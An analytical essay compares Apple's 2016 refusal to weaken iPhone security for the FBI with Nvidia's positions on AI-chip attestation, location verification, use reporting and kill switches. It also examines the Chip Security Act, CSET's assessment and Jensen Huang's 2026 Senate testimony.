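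The companies had their own stake in the case, because a ruling against Apple could have led to similar orders against them. So their briefs are better evidence of what the industry saw as its interests than of how dangerous the program was. Still, their support made it easier for Apple to refuse, since the government could not point to a major American competitor that considered the order reasonable.

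### Having nothing to hand over

A company can avoid some of these disputes by removing its own ability to comply. If it holds no key to a customer's data, a warrant served on the company produces nothing readable. Apple has done this in stages:

1. It made the key depend on the passcode. Before iOS 8, Apple could read much of the data on a locked phone because the phone encrypted it with keys that did not require the passcode. From September 2014, most of the data did require it.
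2. It moved the limit on guesses into hardware. Farook's iPhone 5c enforced the limit in its operating system, which Apple could rewrite. iPhones released since late 2020 have a separate storage component that counts wrong guesses and destroys a secret needed for decryption once there are too many. The component's program is fixed at the factory, so Apple cannot replace it with one that ignores the count.
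3. It tied the keys to the installed software. On recent iPhones, new software can use the existing keys only if someone authorised the update with the passcode. Loading a special system onto a locked phone, as the FBI wanted in 2016, would not give that system the keys.
4. It let customers keep the keys to their backups. Since late 2022 they have been able to do so by turning on Advanced Data Protection, which would have put backups like Farook's out of Apple's reach.

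The San Bernardino order relied on a gap between the first two stages. Apple could no longer bypass a passcode, but it could still remove the limits on guessing one, as prosecutors pointed out in a footnote.

When Apple gives up the keys, customers risk losing their data. Someone who turns on Advanced Data Protection and then loses every device, passcode and recovery method cannot get the data back, and Apple cannot help. This is one reason to keep the setting optional. Apple may also have delayed offering it for political reasons. Reuters reported in January 2020 that Apple had dropped a plan for backups it could not decrypt about two years earlier, after the FBI objected, though Reuters's sources disagreed on whether the objection was the reason.

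The strategy also has a technical limit, because Apple still writes the updates. It could release an update that weakened the protections, and customers would enter their own passcodes to install it. Apple has therefore given up much of its power over locked phones already held as evidence, but much less of its power over phones people still use.

The more serious limit is legal, because a government can ban a product that its maker cannot open, or order the maker to restore the ability. In early 2016 legislators in California and New York proposed fines of $2,500 per phone, several times the price of an iPhone, for selling phones that the maker could not unlock. That April, senators Richard Burr and Dianne Feinstein published a draft federal law requiring companies under court order to produce readable data or help investigators get it. None of these proposals became law, but the British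 government used an existing law against Advanced Data Protection, and Apple withdrew the setting in Britain. Removing the ability to comply works well against a court that can only demand what a company has, but it offers little protection from a legislature, which can decide what the company may sell.

### Why Apple could afford to refuse

Apple had sold about 231 million iPhones in the financial year before the dispute, and no single customer accounted for much of that total. If each of the federal government's roughly two million civilian employees had bought one iPhone a year and then stopped, Apple would have lost less than 1 percent of its unit sales. Buyers also kept their own messages and photos on their phones, so the customers whom the refusal protected had reason to value a promise of privacy.

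The government also had to persuade a judge before it could compel Apple. Apple could publish its objections, hire well-known lawyers and appeal if it lost, and the most immediate penalty it risked was a fine for contempt of court. Even a fine can be hard for a small company to survive. In 2013 a court fined Lavabit $5,000 a day until it handed over its encryption keys, and its founder then closed the service, which had about 400,000 users. Apple could have paid $5,000 a day indefinitely, although a judge could have fined a company of its size much more.

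Finally, the FBI had no say in whether Apple could sell its phones. The phones needed routine approval as radio equipment, but that approval did not depend on Apple helping investigators. China had used a similar approval as leverage in 2014. The iPhone 6 went on sale there about a month late, after the industry ministry questioned Apple about security risks and Apple assured it that the phone contained no backdoors for foreign governments.

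Apple also had millions of individual customers in China, and BOOM suggested that privacy features might appeal even more to people there, because they had reason to fear their own government. Yet Apple moved these customers' iCloud keys to China. One company's behaviour in two countries is limited evidence, but it suggests that independent courts and freedom to sell did more than customers' wish for privacy to make it easier for Apple to refuse. Nvidia, the leading maker of AI chips, has less freedom to sell, because it needs an American export licence to sell its advanced chips in China.

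## What chipmakers are asked to build

The American government can attach conditions to Nvidia's export licences. Since May 2025, members of Congress have been trying to add one that would help detect diversion, the movement of export-controlled chips to a buyer or country not allowed to have them. Tavenner's *Should We Track AI Chips?* cites an estimate that smugglers took more than 450,000 advanced AI chips into China in 2024 and 2025, enough for one or two of the largest AI supercomputers of early 2026.

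People use "chip tracking" loosely for four capabilities, which give outsiders very different amounts of knowledge and power.

| Capability | What the distant party learns or controls | Whether the owner can decline |
|---|---|---|
| Proving identity and software state (remote attestation) | Which chip is replying and what firmware it runs | The owner can block the reply but cannot forge one without the chip's secret key |
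| Location verification by reply time | The greatest distance the chip can be from a known server | The owner can block or delay the reply, which leaves the location unknown |
| Reporting on use | How hard and how long the chip works, and possibly on what | Yes, if the reporting software is optional |
| Disablement | Whether the chip runs, or how fast | Often yes for a remote command, by cutting the connection; no for an expiring licence |

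Only disablement gives the distant party any control over the chip. The last column describes what an owner can physically do, but a licence condition or sales contract can still make it a breach to block the signals, and an owner who blocked them might lose access to new chips.

### How a chip proves what it is

Nvidia's H100, a data-centre chip released in 2022, can already perform remote attestation. The process has four steps:

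1. During manufacture, Nvidia fixes a secret key in the chip. It also signs a certificate for the matching public key, which anyone can use to check the chip's signatures.
2. The party that wants proof sends the chip a challenge, a large random number that it has never used before.
3. The chip combines the challenge with digital fingerprints of the firmware it loaded at start-up, and signs the result. The secret key stays inside the chip.
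4. The other party checks the signature against Nvidia's certificate and compares the fingerprints with Nvidia's list for approved firmware. It also checks that Nvidia has not withdrawn the certificate.

In attestation, a fresh challenge stops a chip's owner from recording one good reply and sending it again later. The random number in Apple's update process served the same purpose on Farook's phone. But whoever controls Apple's signature can change a phone's software, whereas in attestation the chip signs the reply, and checking that signature does not let anyone change the chip.

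Nvidia built attestation for its customers. It lets them check that a chip is genuine and runs unmodified firmware, which a hospital may want to do before sending patient records to a chip it rents in someone else's data centre. A government that asked for attestation would be requesting a feature chipmakers already sell, whereas the FBI asked Apple for a program that did not exist.

A valid reply does not show who is using the chip, for what purpose, or in which country. The reply also depends on Nvidia's records, so anyone who does not trust Nvidia has little reason to trust it.

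### How reply time limits a chip's location

GPS is a poor way to locate AI chips. Its signals often cannot get through data centre walls, and an owner can fake them, as AI Frontiers' *Can “Location Verification” Stop AI Chip Smuggling?* explains. Under most proposals, "landmark" servers in known places would instead time the chip's replies. The chip would sign each reply so that the server can verify which chip sent it.

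Signals in optical fibre cover about 200 km per millisecond. The server measures the round trip, so the greatest possible distance is

maximum distance = 200 km × round-trip time in milliseconds ÷ 2

If a chip replies to a server in Singapore within 4 milliseconds, the chip is within 400 km of the server. It could be in Singapore or in Kuala Lumpur, about 310 km away, but not in Shenzhen, which is about 2,600 km away. A signal needs at least 26 milliseconds to travel from Singapore to Shenzhen and back through fibre. Radio signals travel faster, at about 300 km per millisecond, but even a perfectly straight radio link would need more than 17 milliseconds.

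A chip's reply can take longer than its distance requires, but it can't take less time. Indirect cable routes, network congestion and the time the chip needs to compute its signature all make it look farther away than it is. An owner could also add a delay on purpose. A quick reply is therefore strong evidence that a chip is nearby, but a slow reply is only weak evidence that it is far away. A reply after 30 milliseconds might come from Shenzhen, or from a Singapore data centre with a poor connection. The server can repeat the test many times and keep the fastest result, which removes some of the random delay but not the delay from a long cable route.

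Erich Grunewald, a researcher quoted in Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground*, says that officials "can rule out that the chip is further away" than its intended buyer. How useful that is depends on how far the buyer is from the country officials want to rule out. Hanoi is about 140 km from the Chinese border, so a server there could rule out China only if the chip replied in under about 1.4 milliseconds. To get a reply that fast, the server would have to be very close to the chip, with a direct connection.

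Several landmarks can narrow the area, because the chip must lie within range of all of them. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025) also describes methods that find the point that best fits all the measured delays. These methods give a more precise position, but it is only an estimate, because it depends on a guess about how much of each delay came from distance, which calculating the maximum distance does not require.

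Even a perfect location check would miss some of what export controls are meant to prevent. A Chinese company can rent chips in a Malaysian data centre and use them over the internet, and those chips would pass. (Congress is considering a separate measure on remote access.) The method also cannot find a disconnected chip. It works only if the secret key is still in the chip, since anyone who extracted the key could fake the chip's location by putting the key in a computer beside the landmark.

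The technology for verifying a chip's location is fairly simple. In *Location Verification for AI Chips*, a 2024 paper from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, Asher Brass and Onni Aarne concluded that a software-only version seemed feasible and relatively cheap. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (2026) reports a successful, though rudimentary, prototype on H100 chips.

Nvidia has since developed its own version and will require some foreign cloud companies to use it. Its Fleet Intelligence software estimates a chip's location from communication delays with Nvidia's servers. Reuters reported in December 2025 that the estimates would be about as precise as those of other internet services. That is usually precise enough to identify a country, but less reliable near a border. Nvidia makes the chips, issues their certificates and runs the servers, so an outside party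 has to trust Nvidia for the whole measurement.

### What CSET found

In September 2026 the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a research organisation at Georgetown University, published *Tracking AI Chips*, a broader assessment by Jacob Feldgoise, Kyle Miller and Hanna Dohmen. They judged ways of locating chips by their verifiability, accuracy, security and repeatability.

CSET found that the two best ways to check a chip's location were ping-based location verification, which times the chip's replies to landmark servers, and sending inspectors. It found pings more robust than other ways of locating a chip remotely, and better than inventory software, video inspections and having owners mail chips in. An inventory depends on the owner's honesty, and a video can show a chip without proving where the camera is. Inspectors can see the chip in person, but CSET expects pings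 to cost less than inspections as the number of chips grows. It therefore recommends using pings to find suspicious cases and inspectors to follow them up.

The three researchers also made recommendations about who should run the system:

- At first, each responsible company should choose its own method, so that the industry can test several. The Bureau of Industry and Security, the part of the Commerce Department that controls exports, could later impose the best one.
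- One body should know where each chip is supposed to be and report when it is somewhere else, even after the chip has changed hands several times. It could be the bureau, the chip designer or a trusted third party.
- A third party certified by the bureau should run the landmark servers, to avoid conflicts of interest.

The last recommendation counts against Nvidia's arrangement, in which the company that profits from selling the chips also measures where they are.

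CSET's overall verdict on location verification was cautiously favourable. It expected the method to produce leads for investigators and raise smugglers' costs, at a "feasible but non-trivial cost", but thought it had serious shortcomings that the debate had neglected. Some earlier estimates were more optimistic. Transformer, for example, cites research suggesting that the necessary firmware update might cost less than a million dollars to roll out. The two views are compatible because the update is only part of the expense. Someone also has to run the servers and send a person to check when a chip stops responding, even though it may only have broken down.

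### Reports on use

Location checks cannot show whether a chip is training a large AI model or sitting idle. To show that, the chip or its server has to report the chip's activity. The simplest reports cover power consumption and the share of time the chip is busy. Data-centre operators already collect such figures to find faults, and Fleet Intelligence gives customers similar data on their own chips.

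Even simple figures can reveal the size of a project. An H100 can perform roughly 10¹⁵ operations per second of the kind used in training, and a large training run might achieve 40 percent of that. If reports showed 10,000 of these chips working together at that rate for 30 days, the total would be about 10²⁵ operations, the level at which European Union law presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risks.

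The total does not show what the model is for, or whether the work was a single training run or many small jobs. More detailed reports could show this, but they would expose more of the customer's business. An owner has much more reason to object to them than to a check that a chip is somewhere near Singapore.

### Two ways to stop a chip

Disabling a chip by command works much like updating its software. The maker, or whoever holds the signing key, sends a signed message that identifies the chip. The firmware checks the signature and then shuts the chip down or slows it.

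A chip with an expiring licence runs only while it holds a valid signed licence, and the issuer can stop the chip by not renewing it. The chip must have a clock that its owner cannot turn back, but it does not need a constant connection, since an employee could carry each new licence to the data centre as a file. A licence could instead allow a fixed amount of computing, which the chip would count. Commercial software already uses the basic idea. For example, Nvidia's program for sharing one chip among several virtual computers slows down when it cannot obtain a licence.

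A chip controlled only by remote commands keeps working when it loses contact, so a smuggler can defeat the commands by taking it offline. An expiring licence would eventually stop that chip, but it would also stop an honest owner's chips if a licence server failed for long enough or the maker went bankrupt.

The length of the licence determines who bears more of this risk. If licences last 90 days, a smuggler who has just renewed gets about three months of use, while an honest owner can keep working through an outage of nearly the same length. If they last one day, a smuggled chip stops within a day, but a two-day fault at the issuer could shut down every chip that relies on it. The issuer can give smugglers shorter licences than everyone else only if it can tell them apart in advance.

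In a third design, geofencing, the chip itself applies the restriction, without a remote party deciding. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* describes a chip that determines its own location and restricts its operation in places subject to export controls. Geofencing would work poorly with location checks based on reply time, because a congested network could make a lawful chip look too far away and stop it. A missing or late reply is a reasonable ground for sending an inspector, but a weak one for shutting down a data centre.

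### What the Chip Security Act requires

Representative Bill Huizenga, a Michigan Republican, introduced the Chip Security Act in May 2025. The original text gave the Secretary of Commerce 180 days to require location verification on every covered chip (Office of Rep. Huizenga, *Chip Security Act*, 2025). It also ordered a study of further mechanisms, including a kill switch, that could check a chip's workload or degrade its performance, according to the Center for Cybersecurity Policy's *Congress' Proposed Chip Security Act Threatens to Create New Cyber Vulnerabilities*.

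Later versions are milder. *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33* (Huizenga, 2026), offered for the annual defence bill on 28 June 2026, contains their main terms. Within a year of the law taking effect, Commerce would have to require a "chip security mechanism" on covered products that companies export or move within a foreign country. The mechanism must enable "reliable verification" of whether someone has illegally diverted the product to a destination of concern, such as a country under an American arms embargo. The duty covers chips designed or marketed for data centres, but not those inside the United States.

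Commerce could accept any of four kinds of mechanism:

- periodic audits or inventories at the buyer's approved site;
- periodic declarations that all the chips are accounted for, from an American-headquartered company or another body that Commerce considers reliable;
- ping-based location verification through a trusted landmark server; or
- another method, or a combination, that shows "with significant confidence" that nobody has diverted the chip.

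The bill calls the declarations "attestations", but they are statements by companies, unrelated to the signed replies that chips produce in remote attestation. Neither audits nor declarations require a chipmaker to add anything to its product. However, Commerce would decide which mechanisms to require and could set different rules for different regions and companies. Declarations would suit an American cloud company that keeps continuous control of its chips abroad, while Commerce might insist on pings for a little-known reseller.

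The bill would also let Commerce keep a record of each chip's location and current user, and demand the information it needs from companies in the supply chain. The final rule could require a report to the department whenever a mechanism failed to confirm that a chip was where it should be, after allowing a reasonable time for checks and repairs. The bill does not require chips to report on what they compute.

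In its May 2026 cost estimate, *H.R. 3447, Chip Security Act*, the Congressional Budget Office expected that carrying out the bill would take ten more government employees and cost $12 million through 2031. It did not treat the licence requirements as a mandate on private companies, because exporters already need a licence and have no presumption that they will get one.

### The clause on kill switches

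The June text states that nothing in it "may be construed to direct" Commerce to require a mechanism that may hinder a chip's capability, "such as a kill switch or geofencing mechanism". The same applies to a mechanism that meaningfully undermines the chip's cybersecurity and to a location check that needs physical changes to the hardware.

The clause means that the Act does not order Commerce to require a kill switch. It does not forbid Commerce to require one or a company to build one, so supporters overstate it when they describe it as a ban. The CAIS Action Fund, an advocacy group that backs the bill, claims in *The Chip Security Act* that the law "explicitly forbids" kill switches. The list containing the clause also preserves Commerce's other enforcement powers under export-control law. The bill also lets the department require "enhanced" mechanisms after a later study, which must consider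 ways to prevent unauthorised use of chips.

A court might well conclude that Congress did not want kill switches and read those powers narrowly. But a chipmaker that wanted certainty would need the text to say that Commerce may not require kill switches. The present wording is still a real concession compared with the original bill, which would have had the government study them.

The text also lets Commerce do less. The committee's March version required verification "to the maximum extent practicable", but the June version requires it only as far as is consistent with the recommendations of Commerce's own initial study. The department could also waive the requirements if it found, among other things, that they unduly burdened American competitiveness, though it would have to give Congress 30 days' notice and a quantitative analysis.

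If the June text became law at the end of December 2026, the initial study would be due in July 2027 and the final rule in December 2027. Any enhanced requirements from the next study might not arrive until the end of 2030. Rehman (2026), in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, considers these deadlines far too long. Rehman, who disclaims any legal expertise, also objects that "periodic" inspections need not be random or at short notice, so a dishonest owner could prepare for them. This criticism of the wording is fair, although Commerce could fix the problem in its rules.

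### From committee to the defence bill

The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved the bill on 26 March 2026, probably by a recorded vote of 42–0. Ripon Advance's *GOP members applaud committee action advancing Huizenga’s Chip Security Act* gave that result, and The Lobby News' bill tracker, *Chip Security Act*, lists "Yeas and Nays: 42 - 0", the standard wording for a recorded vote. Bloomberg Law's *Chip Security Bill Advances in House After Super Micro Case* (2026) instead reported a voice vote, which leaves no count. The committee may have used a voice vote for an earlier step that day. Either way, there is no sign of opposition among the members.

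That month the Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, called the tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible", according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026).

Supporters then tried to attach the bill to the National Defense Authorization Act, the defence bill that Congress has passed every year for more than half a century. Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026) reported that Tim Scott, who chairs the Senate Banking Committee, first signalled support for a group of chip bills on 3 December 2026. According to Faisal's *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (2026), House and Senate leaders had already agreed to add three of those bills, including the Chip Security Act, and needed only Scott's approval.

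As of 4 December, the leaders had not released the final text, and both chambers still had to vote on it. The Chip Security Act was likely to become law, but its wording could still differ from the June version.

### Reports that rival states could both trust

Researchers who study possible international agreements on AI want many of the same features. If the United States and China agreed to limit the size of training runs, each would need to know how many advanced chips the other had, where they were, and whether anyone was using them for a forbidden run. Attestation and location checks would help answer the first two questions. Answering the third would require reports on use, which the Chip Security Act does not require.

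The harder problem is getting each state to trust reports from the other's chips. Under export controls, the American government relies on an American chipmaker to help it catch smugglers, but under a treaty, each state would be inspecting the other. China would have little reason to accept a report signed with Nvidia's key, since Washington might have made Nvidia alter the firmware. The United States would have the same doubt about chips from Huawei, China's leading designer. The San Bernardino order illustrates the danger, because a government that can make a company sign special software can also use that software to make a device report falsely.

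Gustavus Simmons, a mathematician at Sandia National Laboratories, worked on a similar problem for nuclear test bans. The plan was to put one state's earthquake sensors on the other's territory to detect underground explosions. The monitoring state had to be sure its host could not alter the readings, while the host wanted to be sure the sensors sent nothing else. By the 1980s Simmons had a solution using digital signatures. The sensor sent its readings unencrypted, so the host could inspect them, and added a signature that the host could check but not forge. Simmons also discovered that some signature methods leave room for a hidden message, so the two sides would have to agree on the method.

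AI chips are harder to monitor because an inspector who saw a company's data and model could steal them. In 2023 the computer scientist Yonadav Shavit proposed a way to reveal less. Each chip would occasionally store a short fingerprint of the model it was training, and the developer would keep a full record of the training run. Inspectors would pick chips at random and read their fingerprints. A computer that both sides trusted would then repeat parts of the recorded training and check that the fingerprints matched, without showing the inspectors the model.

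Random checks can work well even when they cover few chips. If a state used 1 percent of its declared chips for a forbidden run, inspectors who checked 300 declared chips at random would have about a 95 percent chance of finding at least one used in that run. But they could not sample chips that the state had never declared. A use report is therefore only as reliable as the chip count it is based on, so the same proposals also require tracking chips from the factory onwards.

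The power to disable chips would be even harder for two states to share, because neither would let the other hold a command that could stop its data centres. A chip could require signatures from both governments before shutting down, but a state that broke the agreement could then withhold its signature.

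## Nvidia's refusal and its later tracking requirement

China made its distrust of Nvidia's chips public in July 2025, before Congress had voted on any tracking rule. The dispute was about the H20, a data-centre chip Nvidia had made slow enough to sell in China under American export limits. The US government had stopped those sales in April by requiring licences, but in mid-July Nvidia announced that officials had promised to issue them. On 23 July the White House published an AI plan that recommended exploring location verification for advanced chips.

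On 31 July the Cyberspace Administration of China, the country's internet regulator, summoned Nvidia to explain the risk of backdoors in the H20 chip and supply documents. The regulator cited American lawmakers' calls for tracking functions in exported chips. It also said American experts considered Nvidia's technology for locating chips and shutting them down remotely to be mature. It published no evidence that the H20 had either capability.

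Nvidia denied the charge the same day. It gave a fuller answer on 5 August in *No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware*, a post by its chief security officer, David Reber, published in English and Chinese. Reber assured customers that Nvidia's chips had no such functions and urged Washington not to require them. If a law had required kill switches, Nvidia could no longer have given Chinese buyers that assurance. China had provided about $17 billion, or 13 percent, of Nvidia's revenue in its previous financial year, so the company's commercial motive was at least as clear as Apple's.

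Apple was refusing a court order when Cook published his letter in 2016. Nobody had ordered Nvidia to build anything, so Reber was only arguing against proposals.

### Reber's arguments

Reber objected to "built-in controls that can remotely disable GPUs without user knowledge and consent", which he called "a gift to hackers and hostile actors". His main technical argument was that a kill switch creates a single point of failure. Engineers protect important systems with several layers so that no one flaw can bring down the whole system, but anyone who gained control of a kill switch could bypass all the other layers at once.

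This is close to Apple's argument about the program the FBI wanted, but the harm would be different. A thief with that program would have needed the phone in hand to read its data, while a thief with a kill switch could stop many chips from a distance but would learn nothing about their owners' data. Reber noted that hospitals' MRI scanners, air-traffic radar and self-driving cars use Nvidia's processors. Apple had no equivalent argument, since unlocking a phone doesn't stop a machine that people's safety depends on. But Reber's list also included casino machines and game consoles, while the proposals in Congress were about advanced AI chips.

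Reber also argued that the law requires companies to fix vulnerabilities, not create them. His example was Spectre and Meltdown, two processor flaws disclosed by researchers in 2018, which governments and industry worked together to contain. He wrote that this policy was "universally held and beyond question" until recently, but that is historically wrong. American law has required phone carriers to build networks that police can tap since 1994, and Reber himself went on to describe the Clipper chip, the government's plan for access to encrypted calls. Apple's claim in 2016 was narrower and easier to defend, because Apple said only that no court had ever authorised the kind of order the FBI sought.

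Opponents of government access had used the Clipper example long before Nvidia did. Reber wrote that researchers found flaws that could let "malicious parties" tamper with the software. But the flaw Matt Blaze found only let users block investigators' access. The equivalent for AI chips would be a smuggler disabling the kill switch and keeping the chip running. Blaze's flaw is a good reason to doubt that a kill switch would work, but it does not show that one would help hackers. Reber's claim that Clipper undermined users' confidence is better supported, since few people bought the chip.

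Apple had also made an argument about trust, telling Orenstein in the Brooklyn case in October 2015 that extracting data for the government could threaten its customers' trust and tarnish its brand. Reber extended the argument to the whole country, warning that kill switches would "fracture trust in U.S. technology". The Chinese summons was some evidence for this, because the regulator had cited mere proposals as grounds for suspicion. But China also wants its companies to buy Chinese chips, so its government had reason to voice suspicion even if it had none.

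### Optional software and fixed hardware

In his newest argument, Reber objected to comparing a kill switch with features such as "find my phone" and remote wipe, writing that "optional software features, controlled by the user, are not hardware backdoors". He wrote that Nvidia supported software for diagnostics and monitoring if the user knew about it and agreed, but that a hardwired kill switch would be "a permanent flaw beyond user control".

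This combines two separate questions. One is whether a function is in software or hardware, which determines how easily the maker can repair it. Reber was right that mistakes in hardware last longer. Apple could not repair the start-up bug that let the FBI's tools into the iPhone 4, and fixed it only in the next model.

Putting the function in software does not guarantee that the user controls it. Nvidia signs the firmware for its chips, so it could in principle write an update that stops a chip, much as Apple could have written the program the FBI wanted, though the chip's owner would still have to install the update. Nvidia's software for sharing one chip among several virtual computers already slows down when it cannot obtain a licence, but customers accept that condition when they buy it.

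Reber compared a kill switch to a car whose dealer keeps a remote control for the parking brake. In 2014 the New York Times reported that about two million American cars had similar devices, which let lenders block the ignition when borrowers missed a payment. The borrowers had usually agreed to this in their loan contracts, but some said that lenders had shut off their cars on the road. The example supports Reber's worry about misuse. It also shows that buyers will accept remote disablement if they have no better way of getting the product, which may be true of AI chips as well.

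### What Reber left out

The post omits Apple's main political argument, that other governments would demand whatever one government got. That argument would have been awkward for Nvidia, because Apple feared in 2016 that China would ask for the same tool, while in 2025 the Chinese government was complaining that such a tool might be used against it. Reber also made no constitutional argument, but he had little need for one while there was no order to challenge.

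Reporters compared Nvidia's stand with Apple's refusal to help the FBI, but Nvidia does not seem to have made the comparison itself. The post comes closest when it discusses smartphone features, but it does not name Apple. The written statement that Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, gave the Senate in December 2026 does not name Apple either.

### A demand that the bill did not make

Reber's post did not discuss checks on where chips are, though some news reports took it as an objection to location verification. He mentioned "find my phone" only to reject it as a model for a kill switch. When he wrote, the Chip Security Act required location verification, and the bill treated kill switches only as something for the government to study.

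Reber was attacking a real proposal, however. In May 2025 Representative Bill Foster, an Illinois Democrat and former physicist, had told Reuters that he was planning a bill to stop chips from starting up without a proper licence. But that was a different bill, and a reader of Reber's post could easily have concluded that Congress was about to vote on kill switches.

The June 2026 clause in the Chip Security Act, which says the Act does not order kill switches, weaker cybersecurity or hardware changes, met most of Reber's earlier objections. A function that Congress required in a published law would also not be a "secret backdoor". His remaining objection to the bill is that such software should be optional, and Nvidia itself later gave up part of that principle.

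### Whether tracking was feasible

In March 2026, the Semiconductor Industry Association described the bill's tracking requirements as untested and perhaps infeasible, a different objection from Reber's earlier argument that kill switches were dangerous.

Foster, who cosponsored the bill, gave a different account in a November interview with MIT Technology Review. According to Newsroom America, he said Nvidia's representatives had worked with him on the technical questions and told him the company could carry out the measures, recalling their reaction as "yeah, of course we can do this". The representatives put nothing in writing, and Nvidia did not respond to the magazine's request to confirm his account.

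Foster's account is easy to believe, although he had an interest in showing that his bill was practical and no other participant has publicly confirmed it. Nvidia had introduced Fleet Intelligence in December 2025, three months before the association's letter, and had confirmed to Reuters that the software could indicate which country a chip was in. The company would not discuss whether the software could prevent smuggling. Researchers had built a rudimentary but working location check for Nvidia's H100. "Infeasible" was too strong a word for what the association's largest member was already offering its customers, though the association may have been thinking of other members' chips or of the cost of checking every exported chip reliably.

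Foster's account covers only the tracking measures. He did not claim that Nvidia supported the bill or had softened its view of kill switches, and he said he had not asked why the company was not adopting such tools voluntarily. He plans to introduce a stricter bill in 2027 that would require a licence to operate an advanced chip and a check of that licence before the chip could connect. If a chip could not run without a licence, Nvidia would face the demand that Reber rejected, because blocking the chip would be a form of disablement.

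AMD and Intel, Nvidia's main American rivals in data-centre chips, have said much less publicly. Neither seems to have published its own position on location verification or disablement, though both belong to the association that opposed the bill. In 2016 Intel's security chief objected to governments dictating how the company designs its products, but he was defending Apple. Both companies sell server processors with remote attestation for customers who want it, and in 2023 Intel began selling processors with some features locked until the buyer paid for a licence. Neither company could easily argue that these techniques are wrong in themselves, though each could still object to using them for a government.

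### The November requirement

On 30 November 2026 Nvidia announced that it would require "non-US Neocloud providers" to use the Fleet Intelligence software. Neoclouds are companies whose main business is renting out AI chips. The software would let these companies verify the identity and location of their chips for audits by the Bureau of Industry and Security, the export-control agency. It already covered more than 100,000 data-centre chips. Nvidia said it would also continue to inspect customers' sites after delivery.

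Customers could choose whether to install Fleet Intelligence when Nvidia introduced it, but the new rule takes away that choice for one group. The software still meets part of Reber's test, because it adds nothing to the hardware and the customer knows it is there. But for that group it is no longer "optional", the word he used to separate acceptable features from dangerous ones. A cloud company could still switch the software off, but Nvidia could then refuse to supply it with more chips.

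The coverage is small so far. Huang said in October 2025 that Nvidia had shipped six million Blackwell chips in a year, so the 100,000 covered are at most a few percent of the advanced chips in use. By one estimate, smugglers took more than 400,000 chips into China in 2024 and 2025. The rule also applies to neoclouds rather than to every foreign buyer, so it would miss a shell company that bought servers from a reseller and claimed to be using them itself.

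That day, Nvidia also said it was applying the Commerce Department's new remote access rules worldwide and supported efforts in Congress to write those rules into law. The rules address the renting of chips abroad by Chinese companies, which location checks cannot detect.

Stanciuc (2026), in *Nvidia export compliance push aims to 'protect American technology'*, reports that Bloomberg described the overhaul as a shift from Nvidia's past opposition to tighter controls. Much of that opposition concerned sales. Senator Elizabeth Warren accused Huang of lobbying to kill export provisions in the previous year's defence bill, according to a partial transcript in Decoding Fox News (2026), *An Edit of Jensen Huang Testimony*. The provision Nvidia fought hardest would have made chipmakers serve American buyers before Chinese ones. It did not concern tracking, so Nvidia's position on tracking changed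 less than Bloomberg's description might suggest.

### Why Nvidia acted then

Nvidia announced the rule the day before House members questioned Huang behind closed doors for more than 11 hours, and three days before he testified in the Senate. Lawmakers wanted to know how Nvidia's advanced chips had reached China, and particularly whether Megaspeed, a Singapore-based cloud company, had diverted them. That autumn the press had also reported that Huang had had an affair with a former Megaspeed executive, whom American intelligence officials reportedly suspected of links to Chinese intelligence. Huang resigned and soon returned to his post. On the day of the Senate hearing, a Justice Department official said the department had no evidence of wrongdoing by Huang or Nvidia (Mollman and Feldman, 2026, *Jensen Huang hearing*).

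Nvidia probably made the software compulsory when it did because of the scandal. But it had introduced the software a year earlier, so it must have had another reason for creating it. Congress was already considering the Chip Security Act at that time, and Nvidia may have wanted to show that its own method would be enough.

Megaspeed also shows what a location check might have added. Nvidia stopped selling to the company in June 2025, two months before Reber's post, after inspecting its data centres. *Jensen Huang meets Senate scrutiny over AI and national security* (Mollman, 2026) reports that Huang told senators Megaspeed had given the impression of not wanting Nvidia to inspect some of the equipment. As a foreign cloud company, Megaspeed would fall under the new rule. If one of its chips had left Singapore, the chip would have replied late or not at all, and Nvidia would have had more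 evidence than an impression. But a missing reply would have proved little without another inspection.

### Huang before the Senate

Huang testified before the Senate Banking Committee on 3 December. In his opening statement, the committee's chairman, Tim Scott, asked whether American companies could handle such sensitive technology "without perpetual oversight" (Hendrix, 2026, *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee*). Nvidia faced hostile senators from both parties, whereas Apple had faced a divided public in 2016 and had most of its industry on its side.

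Huang's position changed most clearly on whether smuggling was happening. In May 2025 he had said there was no evidence that anyone was diverting AI chips. Now he told Scott, "Regretfully, I do believe that computers are being smuggled with our chips in it." He said that Nvidia sells chips to computer makers, which build them into machines for data centres and cloud companies, and that "leakages" occur along the way. CBS News reported that he had "great confidence" that Nvidia's own customers did not send chips to China, and he still said he did not believe Megaspeed had done so.

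This explanation helps Nvidia because it places the smuggling further down the supply chain, where the company has less control. It is also a good argument for location checks, because a chip that replies to a server can be located whoever has it, while checking buyers before a sale cannot reveal what happens after the second or third resale. When Senator Andy Kim asked about companies that rent computing power to others, Huang said identifying the end users was difficult because "they're not my customers".

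Huang named Fleet Intelligence as one of Nvidia's answers to smuggling but acknowledged that some customers or countries might not accept it, as Mollman and Feldman reported. In his prepared text, *Statement of Jensen Huang* (2026), he wrote that "no company alone can stop smuggling" and called for industry and government to work together. He also wrote that the government sets policy and that Nvidia's responsibility is "to comply fully". In 2016, Cook had told customers that Apple felt it had to speak up against what it saw as government overreach.

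The statement doesn't mention disablement or the Chip Security Act. Scott urged Huang to give "full throated" support to the Act and the other chip bills that senators hoped to add to the defence bill. There is no public sign that Huang endorsed the Act or withdrew Reber's objection to kill switches.

### How far Nvidia has moved

| Capability | Nvidia's position in August 2025 | Nvidia's position in early December 2026 |
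|---|---|---|
| Remote attestation | A feature for customers who want it | Foreign neoclouds must be able to prove their chips' identity |
| Location verification | Not mentioned in Reber's post | Foreign neoclouds must use Nvidia's own method |
| Reports on use | Acceptable with the user's knowledge and consent | No announced duty to give the government such reports |
| Disablement | Rejected | No public change |

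Nvidia can still say that it has no tool for disabling its chips, the answer that served Apple best in 2016. But it has built a tool for locating them that helps the government enforce the law, which Apple never did for the FBI, and has required customers to use it before any statute did.

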